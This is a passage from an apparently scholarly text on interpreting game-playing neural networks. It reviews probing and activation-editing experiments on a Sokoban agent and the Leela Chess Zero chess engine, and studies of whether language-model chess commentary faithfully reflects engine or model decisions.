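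The sentence about danger would be mechanistically faithful, in Foutter and colleagues' sense, only if the network used such a step to choose its action. Testing this requires editing the activations instead of the state, as researchers did with an agent that plays Sokoban.

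## Sokoban: reading a plan in the network and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues used the activations of a Sokoban-playing network to read where the agent was going to push each box. They then changed those activations, and the agent took a different route. They used no language model and presented their results as arrows on a grid. The same results could be written as sentences, so their tests set a standard for any decoder that puts activations into words.

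### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push a box but never pull it, so a single push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. Planning a route before pushing any boxes therefore helps, and researchers often use the game to test planning algorithms.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is model-free, meaning that it has no built-in simulator of the game or procedure for searching through future moves. Its core is a stack of three recurrent layers, which carry numbers over from one move to the next. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board, laid out like the board. The network runs through the stack three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

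DRC agents solve more levels when forced to stand still for the first few moves while the ticks continue. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six such "thinking steps" let their agent solve an extra 4.7% of levels. This could be a sign of planning, but learned rules of thumb might also benefit from more computation. Bush and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

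### An arrow for every square

The team guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and defined two concepts to look for. Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, or "never" if it won't. Agent Approach Direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the team could label the squares only after each episode ended.

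They then trained linear probes on each layer. A probe gives each of the five possible answers a score,

l_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers at one square and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights for answer k. The highest score wins. Such a probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself. As a control, the team trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. They also tried larger probes that took in a 3×3 patch around the square.

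Most squares on a board play no further part in the solution, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. The team therefore used the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). For the answer "up", P is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and R is the share of true "up" squares it finds. The table shows F1 averaged over the five answers, so each direction counts as much as "never".

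| Concept and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square control is easy to beat because its only input is what stands on that square. The 3×3 control is a fairer comparison, and it still does much worse than the activation probes. Enlarging the patch helps the control far more than it helps the activation probes, which suggests that the network stores the arrow for a square at that square.

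The network apparently represents where each box will go without storing a list of upcoming actions, such as "left, left, up, right". The team also tested for such a list by training probes on a whole layer at once to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but they were only somewhat better than probes trained on the raw board. If a decoder produced a list of upcoming actions, the list would therefore probably be made up.

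### How the plan forms

The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. To see how these routes develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks per episode. Over those ticks, the arrows came to match its later behavior better. In individual levels, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grew at once.

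In one level, the arrows at the first tick showed a box going down through a corridor to the central target. This route was shorter, but the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from getting behind it. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. This is good evidence that the network evaluates its plans, though the team designed the level to make the plan easy to see and describes this part of its evidence as qualitative.

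The example also shows a problem with the scoring. The labels record what the agent eventually did, so the early arrows into the corridor count as errors even if the probe correctly read the network's plan at that tick. Training a language decoder to match an agent's later behavior would likewise penalize it for accurately reporting a plan that the network later dropped.

### Writing a different route into the activations

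To test whether the agent uses these arrows, the team added a probe's weights for the answer they wanted to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k.

They built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solved by the short route. In 200 levels the routes were paths for the agent to walk, and in another 200 they were paths for a box. Each set of 200 came from flipping and rotating 25 designs. They wrote "never" on squares along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so just disrupting the network wasn't enough. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar size.

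| What the team added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked much more often than the random vectors and far more consistently. The random vectors sometimes did surprisingly well, but their success rates varied between vectors with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so a successful demonstration with a single vector would be weak evidence.

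In the team's published examples, they applied the probes again a few moves after an intervention and found a complete new route, although they had written in only its beginning. The network had apparently filled in the rest. We would expect this if the edit changed a plan, and it is harder to explain if the edit only influenced the next move.

The team could also improve the agent's play. In a further 200 levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to another box. Without thinking steps, the agent failed all of them. Writing in an arrow for walking into the corridor, or one for pushing the first box aside, let it solve levels it had failed. But at layer 2, where the one-square probes read box directions most accurately, the box arrow worked no better than random vectors.

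### A second network, with weaker control

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC network and tested similar probes on it. Each edit was the smallest change to the activations that raised the probe's score above a chosen level. They tested whether the agent followed the new instruction at ordinary moments in standard levels. Their "best case" measure counts an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions worked, because the agent did not follow edits that would obviously trap a box.

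| What the probe reads | F1 | Edits followed, average | Edits followed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, yet edits based on the box probe almost never worked. The figure for the agent's direction is lower than the 98.8% in the earlier table because the tests differed. The levels with two routes gave the agent a choice of path, whereas an agent pushing a box has little choice about where to walk. Taufeeque's team could also steer their agent in a level with two equally good paths. They concluded that the network mainly plans the movements of the boxes and relies on its plan for the agent when the box movements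 don't determine the agent's path.

The two teams disagreed more about whether the agent searches, meaning that it compares several plans and picks the best. Bush's team thought the agent's planning strongly resembled a search that works from both ends. Taufeeque's team thought the agent's behavior suggested search, but they found no sign that it stored several plans at once or attached values to plans. They considered the evidence that a plan causes the agent's actions conclusive, but the probes' evidence for search very slight.

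A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), supports part of each view. It found that individual channels (each one of the 32 numbers at every square) already represented directions of movement, so probes weren't needed. Some of the weights connecting these channels extend a route one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, and stronger routes suppress conflicting ones. The network therefore builds and revises routes from both ends, but it doesn't score complete plans as textbook search does.

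The team tested the channels by wiping what each channel had stored from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 channels that carry routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The main results also held for four more networks trained from different random starting points.

In the 2024 experiments, the agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, which lowered its reward. When Taufeeque's team replaced these circles with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. This supports the explanation that the agent walks in circles to gain time. But a probe for whether the agent was in a circle reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". The explanation may therefore be true of the agent's training and behavior even if a decoder could not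 read it from the activations.

### When the activations are worth reading

If activations contain a plan, they should help an observer predict the agent's actions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on four kinds of Sokoban agent. They trained one network to predict an agent's next five actions from the board and the agent's current action. They trained another to do the same with some of the agent's internal computation as an extra input. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

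The largest gains came from agents that plan explicitly. MuZero, for example, simulates many lines of play in a learned model of the game before each move. When the predictor was given the line MuZero had explored most, its accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. The gains were moderate for both the DRC agent and IMPALA. Because IMPALA shows no sign of planning, it is hard to attribute the DRC agent's gain to its plan. Chung and colleagues point out that activations may present the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

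The DRC result doesn't mean its activations hold no plan. MuZero's simulated line is already a list of actions, which is what the predictor had to produce. The DRC stores directions by square, so a predictor has to work out the order in which the agent will use them. That probably explains part of the difference in results, since the whole-layer probes for future actions also did poorly.

The team also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. Internal activations didn't improve these predictions for the DRC or IMPALA. The blue square had no effect on reward, so the agents had no reason to track it, and their activations would have given a decoder little information about it.

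Simulating an agent is a strong alternative to reading its activations. When the team ran the DRC and IMPALA agents in an accurate learned model of the game and watched them, they got better predictions than from the explicit planners' plans. When the learned model was poor, however, action predictions from these simulations generally suffered more than those from plans. Someone who has a good simulator and only wants to know what an agent will do can run the agent in it. Reading the activations is worthwhile when no good simulator exists, or to learn what happens inside the network before it chooses a move.

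### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network plays strong chess even without the search, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it considers future moves on its own. Like the DRC, the network keeps a separate set of activations for each square. The paper uses about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, and studies the third move of each solution, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

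They used activation patching, much as Mini and colleagues did in the maze network, copying the activations at one square from a run on a slightly altered position into a run on the original. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move would land, patching the most influential other square lowered the log odds by 0.55.

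A probe also predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network. The team chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, so these results don't describe the network's ordinary play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

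Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different move. The usual signs of look-ahead were all present. Later layers had shifted toward safer play, and when the team steered the network away from safety, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A decoder's description of a middle layer could therefore be right that the network represents the winning line and still give readers the wrong explanation of the move.

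A probe can detect only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided a fixed list of concepts by breaking the computation of a newer Lc0 network into many small features, only a few of which are active at once. People then named the features and checked some of the names against the rules of chess.

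In their main example, White can checkmate by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly below that of a pawn capture. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the team copied this feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. When they deleted the feature that marks White's pawn on g2, the probability rose to 90.6%. Removing the actual pawn from the board had nearly the same effect, raising it to 91.7%.

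Lin and colleagues explain that the pawn leads the network to overvalue defense. This explanation is less certain than the pawn's effect, because the edits they used to trace the intermediate steps changed the moves' probabilities by only about two to four percentage points.

### One sentence and its checks

Suppose a decoder generated this explanation from the Sokoban agent's activations: "The agent now plans to push the box on this square to the right, and this plan affects the route it takes." The experiments support each part of that explanation.

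| Words | What supports them |
|---|---|
| "At this moment" | The arrows change from tick to tick, so a reading holds only for the tick it comes from. In one of Taufeeque's levels, the agent followed a route the team had written in, then switched to a simpler one as soon as they stopped editing. |
| "the agent plans" | The arrows join into routes, match later behavior better after extra ticks, and change when a route turns out to be blocked. |
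| "to push the box to the right" | The one-square probe for box pushes at layer 2 has an F1 of 0.92 for "right", compared with 0.31 for the same probe on the raw board. |
| "on this square" | Activations at a single square are nearly as informative as those of the surrounding patch. |
| "this plan affects the route it takes" | Writing in different arrows changes the route, and random vectors of similar size do so much less often. |

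These checks establish what the arrows mean and do in general. To be sure the sentence is true on a particular board, someone would have to edit the arrows on that board and see whether the route changes.

Even small additions to a description of the plan would go beyond the evidence. Adding "in order to reach the left-hand target" would be justified only if the arrows led there, and the separate probe for the next target offers little support because it was inaccurate and nearly useless for steering. To test "because the shorter route is blocked", someone would have to unblock that route and see whether the arrows return to it. A language decoder can add a purpose or a rejected alternative to any sentence, whereas a probe can only pick the wrong one of five answers, so each addition needs its own test.

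The hardest part of this research may be working out what to test. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, without giving them the 11 published findings. Their system recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. It did better at probing than at interventions, and it missed that plans grow from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%, and the records suggest that early on they chose unsuitable things to probe for.

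### What the arrows leave out

The arrows describe only the part of the computation that the researchers' concepts cover. In 2025, Taufeeque's team inspected all 96 channels by hand and could find no meaning for 21 of them. Those 21 are among the 37 channels that don't carry routes, and wiping all 37 still made the agent worse. A linear probe would also miss anything the network stores in a more complicated form. An explanation based on the arrows can therefore be true and still omit something that affected the move.

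The DRC is also unusually easy to read because its activations have the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. Lc0 has a similar advantage. Bush's team report evidence of planning in DRC networks of other sizes and in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, along with preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

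## Chess commentary with and without the engine's concepts

The Sokoban probes could choose only among five answers. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) presents a chess method, concept-guided commentary, that produces written comments. Similar probes read 21 chess concepts from the activations of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), and GPT-4o writes a comment about the ones that a move affects most. These comments were more accurate than those GPT-4o wrote unaided, but it is much less clear that they explain an engine's choice. A language model can also choose a chess move and explain it without an engine. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested how much such explanations reveal about the move.

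### What Lc0 takes in and puts out

Lc0's neural network receives a position as 112 grids, each with one number per square. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, some grids mark where each side's pieces stand, others do the same for the last seven half-moves (single turns by one player), and others record information such as castling rights. The network has two outputs. The policy output gives a probability to each of 1,862 possible moves, and the program leaves out illegal moves. The value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

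In normal play, Lc0 searches through promising moves, uses its network to assess the resulting positions, and plays the move it explored most. The network learns from games Lc0 plays against itself. Training pushes the policy output toward the moves the search explored most and the value output toward the result of the game, as Sandmann and colleagues describe.

Lc0's training doesn't connect its activations to words. A user can get move probabilities, an evaluation and the expected line of play, but has to work out why Lc0 chose a move. Chess experiments by Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network may look ahead internally, but it doesn't produce a verbal description of the results.

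In *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, Zang, Yu and Wan (2019) trained a small chess engine together with networks that wrote comments from its internal summary of the board. They used moves and comments from GameKnot, a chess forum. People rated the best version 3.61 out of 5 overall, but simple templates scored 3.56 and were rated slightly more accurate. The engine's activations influenced the text, but the system, like the Frogger generators, learned to imitate people's comments on people's moves.

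In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used probes on the activations of two Go networks to predict which Go terms a human comment would contain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.91 for "pincer", a corner attack, and about 0.7 for "atari", a threat to capture. The probes predicted the terms better from a trained network than from an untrained one of the same design. Tomlin and colleagues do not claim that either network uses these concepts to choose moves.

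### A direction for each concept

Kim and colleagues took their concepts from Stockfish 8, an older engine that can score a position on separate features. Material, imbalance and pawns each have a single score for both sides together. The other nine features each have one score for White and one for Black: knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, space and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop).

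For each concept, Stockfish scored 200,000 positions from the chess site Lichess. The team labeled the top 5% positive and the bottom 5% negative, which gave 10,000 of each. They ran these positions through an Lc0 network called T78 and recorded the activations at layer 40, the last layer before the two outputs. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, then found a flat boundary between the positive and negative examples. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the concept vector, v_c. For a position x with activations h(x), the concept's score is

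s_c(x) = v_c · h(x).

A higher score means the activations look more like those of the positive examples. The classifiers averaged 91% accuracy on test positions. Accuracy was almost perfect for rooks and space, but only 74% for White's queens and 75% for Black's bishops.

The average probably overstates how well the probes would work in ordinary use. The training and test data contained only extreme examples and left out the middle 90% of positions, which are harder to classify. Kim and colleagues also report no control like the raw board in the Sokoban study or the untrained network in the Go study. A control matters because a program can compute some of these concepts, such as material, just by counting pieces, so reading material from Lc0's activations reveals little about how Lc0 processes chess positions.

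The choice of layer may matter as well. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed another chess network for concepts such as control of the center. Accuracy reached about 85% in early layers but typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. The layer closest to the move may therefore not be the best place to look for human concepts, although Lc0's last layer evidently still holds many of Stockfish's.

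### From a score to a comment

To explain a move, the program calculates each score before and after it and ranks the concepts by the difference:

d_c = v_c · (h(x′) − h(x)),

where x′ is the position after the move. Suppose the score for Black's passed pawns rises from 0.3 to 1.2, while the score for White's space stays at 2.0. Passed pawns rank higher because the move changed their score, even though space has the higher score in both positions.

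GPT-4o receives the position, the move, an engine's evaluation and the names of the top concepts. The prompt also includes sample comments, encourages step-by-step reasoning, and lists every attack on an enemy piece so that GPT-4o is less likely to mention pieces that aren't there. The team hoped this information would also help GPT-4o ignore concepts that the program had ranked too high.

In one published example, Black moves the queen to d3, and the selected concepts are pawns, Black's passed pawns and White's king safety. With these concepts, GPT-4o wrote that the move reinforces "the threat of the passed c3 pawn" and prepares to support its advance. With neither the concepts nor the evaluation, it wrote that the queen was avoiding exchanges. With the evaluation alone, it claimed a threat to capture a rook. The paper marks both of these claims as wrong.

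### Better comments, according to people

Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves from GameKnot games. The comments came from three versions of GPT-4o, the original forum, and a network that Jhamtani and colleagues had trained on such forum comments in 2018. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Fluency | Average words |
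|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum players | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 15.6 |
| Jhamtani's network | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 28.5 |

With the full method, GPT-4o's comments were about as accurate as the forum players' and more informative. The 2018 network scored slightly higher on correctness, but its comments were short and left out most of what mattered. The raters agreed moderately about correctness and much less about the other qualities.

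The full method reduced some types of error but not others. With the evaluation alone, 28% of GPT-4o's comments referred to illegal moves or missing pieces, and 40% misjudged an immediate tactical advantage. The full method reduced these rates to 20% and 26%. Errors about long-term advantages went from 26% to 28%, and wrong evaluations of the move or position from 30% to 34%, but these changes are too small to mean much. The lack of improvement on long-term advantages is surprising, since many of the concepts, such as space and passed pawns, concern them.

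Part of the improvement may have come from the rest of the prompt. Kim and colleagues' method includes the list of attacks, but they describe the version with an evaluation only as GPT-4o plus the engine's evaluations. If that version lacked the list, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. They also did not give GPT-4o randomly chosen concepts, which would have shown whether it needed the right ones or just benefited from a reminder to discuss chess ideas.

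The team also built GCC-Eval, an automatic judge in which a language model rates comments with an engine's evaluation as a hint. It gave the full method 0.89 for relevance, GPT-4o with the evaluation 0.81, and GPT-4o alone 0.79. People had given GPT-4o alone only 0.49, so the judge seems to overrate this kind of prose. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.40 to 0.56, depending on the quality being rated, but it does not rate correctness.

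*Hallucinations on the Board* later tested the judge on 264 comments in which at least half the checkable claims were false. The judge gave 39.8% of them a high score for relevance and 25% a high score for completeness. Newer language models still make such errors. GPT-5.4 got 22% of its checkable claims wrong without chess tools and 9.2% with them, but it covered about 44% of the ideas that experts had considered important in both cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro covered many more of these ideas with tools than without.

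### Where the engine's part ends

Forum players chose the moves discussed in the rated comments, and Lc0 only processed the positions before and after each move. A comment might therefore give a good reason for a player's move without explaining any decision by Lc0. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes work of this kind as seeking to justify why a given move "makes sense".

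The problem would remain even if Lc0 had chosen the move. A concept ranks high because its score changed, whether or not that change led Lc0 to choose the move. The formula for d_c compares two sets of activations and doesn't include the probability of the move or of any alternative. Suppose Lc0 captures a knight to stop a checkmate. The capture changes the material score, so the comment may well say that the move wins a knight, although Lc0 would have made the same move if the captured piece had been a pawn.

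GPT-4o then adds information that isn't in the concept scores. In the queen example, the probes supplied "Black's passed pawns", but GPT-4o had to work out that the relevant pawn was on c3. It also added the purpose of supporting the pawn's advance, and both additions may be correct. GPT-4o never receives the activations, whereas newer systems feed them directly to a language model.

Kim and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 1,000 chess puzzles in which one move delivers checkmate. It solved 56.4% of them, and 73.6% when the prompt mentioned that a checkmate in one move was available. They conclude that a suitable concept is a powerful hint. But the hint didn't include the move, so GPT-4o must have found the extra solutions with its own knowledge of chess. When it comments on a move, it can use that knowledge to give a reason that is correct for the position but has nothing to do with the engine.

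The method may not need Lc0's activations. Stockfish 8 could score the same 21 concepts before and after a move, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these direct scores would be more accurate. They prefer concept vectors partly because a strong network may represent concepts that people don't know, and because the vectors could help find the cause when the network goes wrong. The first reason doesn't apply here, since these vectors were trained to reproduce Stockfish's labels. The second could apply, but only if someone shows that the concepts affect the network's moves.

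*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tested whether the ideas in a comment hold in new positions. For each of 100 starting positions, a newer version of Stockfish played on from its best move and from a weaker one. A language model turned each comment into yes-or-no tests written in code. A good test should return "yes" when the advantage from the best move remains, and "no" after the weaker move or after a later mistake has thrown the advantage away. The score is the lowest of the accuracies on these three kinds of position, so a test that always returns "yes" gets zero.

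When the language model Claude Fable 5 wrote the commentary, its concept-guided comments averaged 0.051, only slightly more than the 0.031 for its unaided explanations. Press and Golubev's method, which first builds a library of ideas that occur more often in winning positions, scored 0.296. The concept-guided comment on one knight move was that the knight was centralized, which is also true in many positions where the advantage is gone. The test favors general rules over remarks about a single position, and comments that the model couldn't turn into acceptable code scored zero. Press and Golubev state that the test does not measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning.

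### Guessing the move from the explanation

When a language model chooses the move itself, the same network plays and comments. Its explanation could in principle draw on whatever led to the move, but the model could also make up an explanation to fit. Parfenova tested this mainly with GPT-4.1-mini, on 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess with known solutions. The model's explanations were brief, calculation-style or teaching-style. Only 42% to 59% of its answers were legal moves, depending on the style, and fewer than 10% matched the solution.

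Parfenova's measure, move recoverability, is the share of explanations from which another reader can work out the move:

R = (moves guessed correctly) / (number of explanations).

A language model receives the board and the explanation. Parfenova calls this model a decoder, but "guesser" is less confusing because it works from text rather than activations. Guessing would be easy if the explanation named the move, so a program first removes such clues. Strict masking removes explicit moves, such as "Ke6" for a king move to e6. Maximal masking also removes squares, direct descriptions of moves and words about promoting a pawn. This leaves fewer clues but may also delete legitimate parts of the reason.

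Under strict masking, with GPT-4.1-mini as the guesser, R was 0.38 to 0.40 for the move the explanation defended and 0.06 to 0.09 for the correct move, so the explanations conveyed the model's own choice much better than the correct one. Guessing was no easier from longer, calculation-style explanations than from brief ones.

The higher figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1-mini was guessing its own moves. It might have chosen the same move again from the board alone, and Parfenova did not run that control for this guesser. With Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B as guessers, R for the chosen move fell to between 0.06 and 0.10, still higher than for the correct move, which they recovered at most 2.5% of the time.

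Parfenova ran more complete controls with these two guessers on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often their first guess was the move GPT-4.1-mini chose.

| What the guesser received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| Explanation only | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Board and strictly masked explanation | 0.073 | 0.020 |
| Board and maximally masked explanation | 0.073 | 0.027 |
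| Board and explanation from another puzzle | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 0.680 | 0.737 |

Most of the apparent success came from clues that gave the move away. After the program masked them, guessers did so little better with the explanation than with the board alone that the difference could be chance. The improvement was small partly because of the guessers' limitations. With strict masking, Llama returned a usable move in only 44% of cases, and the rest counted as failures. Among its usable answers, it was right 17% of the time with the masked explanation and 9% with the board alone. A stronger chess player might get more out of the same text.

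### Convincing chess language

An explanation written for one chess puzzle can make a language model less likely to rank the correct move highly in another. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank every legal move by the probability it assigned to the text of that move, with and without an explanation in the prompt. In the puzzles used for brief explanations, the correct move was among the top three 42% of the time with the board alone, but 26% of the time with a brief explanation from a different puzzle. The figure fell from 40% to 22% for calculation-style explanations and from 36% to 30% for teaching explanations.

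After maximal masking, GPT-4.1-mini's explanations of the right puzzle changed these figures by at most six percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically clear. Irrelevant text hurt more reliably than relevant text helped. Any test that uses a language model in place of a human predictor, as the Crafter benchmark does, therefore needs mismatched explanations as a control, because an explanation may change the model's predictions just by sounding like chess.

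Using familiar chess terms did not guarantee a good move either. Parfenova checked whether each explanation used motif words that suit the type of endgame, such as "promotion" or "opposition" (a standoff between the kings) in pawn endings. In pawn endings, explanations with such words had a recoverability of 0.55, compared with 0.26 for those without, but the share of correct moves was 14% compared with 11%. In rook endings, recoverability was also higher with such words, at 0.52 compared with 0.40, but the share of correct moves was lower, at 9% compared with 14%.

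When Parfenova took other features of the puzzles and explanations into account, the link between motif words and recoverability was no longer clear. Motif words may be more common in puzzles where the move is easier to guess, rather than making an explanation more specific to its move. The finding that motif words don't indicate a correct move is more useful to a reader, who might otherwise take "the king gains the opposition" as a sign that the model has calculated the ending.

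Parfenova calls recoverability a "behavioral proxy for faithfulness", not direct evidence of the computation behind a move. A model could choose a move for one reason and write a different reason that points to the same move, and the guesser would still succeed. The guesser could also fail on a faithful explanation if the true reason, such as "this pawn must advance", fits several moves.

Parfenova mentions concept-guided commentary as related work but did not apply the test to it. A high score would be weak evidence about the engine, because GPT-4o receives the move before it writes and could identify it perfectly even if every concept score were wrong. A simple first check would be to replace the concepts with ones from another position and see whether the comment still gives much the same reason. If it does, GPT-4o is probably supplying the reason itself.

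Testing whether a concept affects Lc0's choice of move requires an intervention like the ones in Sokoban. Kim and colleagues took their concept vectors from the layer that feeds both outputs, so an experimenter could easily add a multiple of one there and see whether the move's probability changes. The probes' accuracy does not reliably predict the result, as the Sokoban probe for the next box showed.

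## LLAMIA and QUEEN: language models that read a chess engine's activations

Concept-guided commentary reduced Lc0's activations to a few concept names before GPT-4o wrote anything. Two systems from 2026, LLAMIA and QUEEN, instead feed the activations directly to a language model. LLAMIA comments on chess games and predicts which moves people will play and which puzzles they will like. QUEEN chooses its own moves and explains them. Experiments with both systems show that the activations greatly improve the output, but they do not show that any particular sentence is true of the engine.

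### Thirty-two tokens from the engine

In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) built LLAMIA from two existing networks. BT4 is a strong Lc0 network with 240 million parameters, and Qwen3 is a general-purpose language model, which they used in three sizes up to 14 billion parameters.

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers before processing it. LLAMIA adds a small network called LatentBridge, which converts activations from layer 14 of BT4's 15 layers into 32 lists of the same kind:

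z = H(G(s)).

Here s is the position, G(s) is the engine's activations, H is LatentBridge, and z is the 32 new tokens. The language model processes these tokens alongside ordinary words. It chooses when to query the engine, and each query also returns a short text listing moves with their probabilities and evaluations. It can try a move, query the engine about the resulting position, and take the move back.

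The team trained the system in two stages, leaving Lc0 unchanged in both. They first froze the language model and trained LatentBridge on 5 million positions, mainly so the language model could name Lc0's preferred move from the 32 tokens. They then trained LatentBridge and the language model together by reinforcement learning, with a different reward for each task. For predicting a person's move, the reward was higher when the model ranked the actual move higher. For judging puzzles, it was higher when the model came closer to the ratings of users on the chess site Lichess. For comments, the reward was a score from GPT-4o, which compared each comment with a human one, using Lc0's best lines as guidance.

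None of these rewards depends on whether a comment describes Lc0's computation. The comments are about moves that people played, as in concept-guided commentary. If a good human reason for a move differed from what Lc0 computed, training would favor the human reason.

### Verbalization debt

To measure what the activations add, Harini and colleagues trained LLAMIA-Verb, which has the same language model, engine, data and training method as LLAMIA but receives only the engine's text. They call the gap between the two systems the verbalization debt, meaning the performance lost by putting the engine's state into words. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter versions.

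| Task | Measure | Text only | LLAMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting people's moves, ordinary games | Percent correct | 45 | 53 |
| Predicting people's moves, unusual conditions | Percent correct | 39 | 49 |
| Puzzle difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Puzzle interest | Rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Reasons for single moves | Overlap with human wording | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Commentary on whole games | GPT-4o's score, 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

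A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Some results differ between the paper's tables (another table gives 0.67 for puzzle difficulty), but the figures for interest and commentary are consistent.

The gap is widest for puzzle interest, which Lichess users express by voting puzzles up or down. A list of good moves and evaluations reveals little about whether a solution is surprising or elegant. Using a larger language model didn't close the gap. The largest text-only version scored 0.08, while the smallest LLAMIA, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.38. GPT-5, given the engine's text, scored 0.10.

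Harini and colleagues tested only one kind of text, so their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the signal behind puzzle interest has no faithful equivalent in text. They suggest that the signal lies in how Lc0 spreads probability over all the legal moves and how the evaluation varies between them. A program could write out those numbers too, though the list would be long. The debt they measured comes from using a short summary, and a fuller one might reduce it.

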